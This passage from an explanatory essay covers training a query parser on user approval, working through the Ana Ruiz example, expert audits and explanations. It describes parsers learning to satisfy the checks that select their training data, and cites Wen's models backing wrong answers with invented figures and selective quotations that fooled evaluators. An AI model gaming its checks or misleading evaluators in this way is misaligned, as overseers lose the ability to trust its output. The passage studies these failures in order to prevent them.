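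Simpler checks can make the same mistakes as users. The cancer-trial assistant requires each query it generates as an example to return at least one row, a rule that would discard the right query for Ana Ruiz and keep the wrong one. Rejecting queries that fail to run is safe, as long as the parser also loses reward for them. But once any check is used to select training data, even a reliable one such as a check for a missing year, the parser learns to satisfy that check too, as happened with the screening model in the booking experiment. An operator with two good checks might therefore use one for training and the other only for measurement.

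Expert audits of approved items address the gap in the loop that Iyer and colleagues built, where the programmer saw only what users had rejected. In the example about Ruiz, suppose an expert checks a random share $s$ of the approved pairs and deletes the wrong ones. Keeping approved pairs then multiplies the odds of the wrong query by

$$\frac{0.8\,(1-s)}{0.6}$$

in each round. This is below 1 whenever $s$ is above a quarter. The same share is enough for reward maximisation if the expert sets the reward of a wrong approval to 0, since the wrong query then earns $0.8(1-s)$ on average and the right one still earns 0.6.

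Checking a quarter of all approvals would take a lot of expert time, and a small random sample can easily miss the problem. If 3.5% of the approved pairs are wrong, an audit of 85 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong pair, but it would include only one or two questions of a kind that makes up 2% of the traffic. It makes more sense to sample each kind of question separately, with extra attention to questions where two likely queries return very different tables. The expert has to read the query, because an expert who looks only at the table could make the same mistake as the user. Wen and colleagues warn that spot-checking a model's outputs can mislead developers too.

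OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its own case. It said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and would add evaluations for flattery.

Operators can also change what the user sees. If the system explains an empty table by adding that Ruiz has three ACL papers from other years and none from 2016, more users may approve it. Once users approve the empty table more often than the list that ignores the year, the right query earns the higher reward and the feedback trains the parser correctly. Showing "no condition on the year" beside the wrong list would also help, by making users less likely to approve it. *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* covers a related approach for questions about texts.

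 In that 2022 study, explanations that a system had learned to give from users' feedback helped people judge whether its answers were right.

Explanations help only if the parser cannot distort them. Wen's models learned to support wrong answers with invented figures and selective quotations, which evaluators found more convincing than the untrained models' clumsier inventions. An explanation that fixed software generates from the query, like the statements on the form for map queries, is safer than the trained model's description of its own work.

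Repeated training on user feedback has worked where users can check an answer directly. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, studied systems that answer a question by copying a phrase from a given passage. People asked questions they wanted answered, saw the system's answer and gave feedback, and the researchers then retrained and redeployed the system. Over thousands of interactions, the answers improved whether the system had started with little training data or more. Feedback also showed promise for adapting a system to a new subject.

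The users in that study could check the answer against the passage it came from. A wrong phrase can still look right to a careless reader, but the evidence against it is on the screen. Users who see a list of Ruiz's papers have no such evidence unless the system prints the year beside each title.
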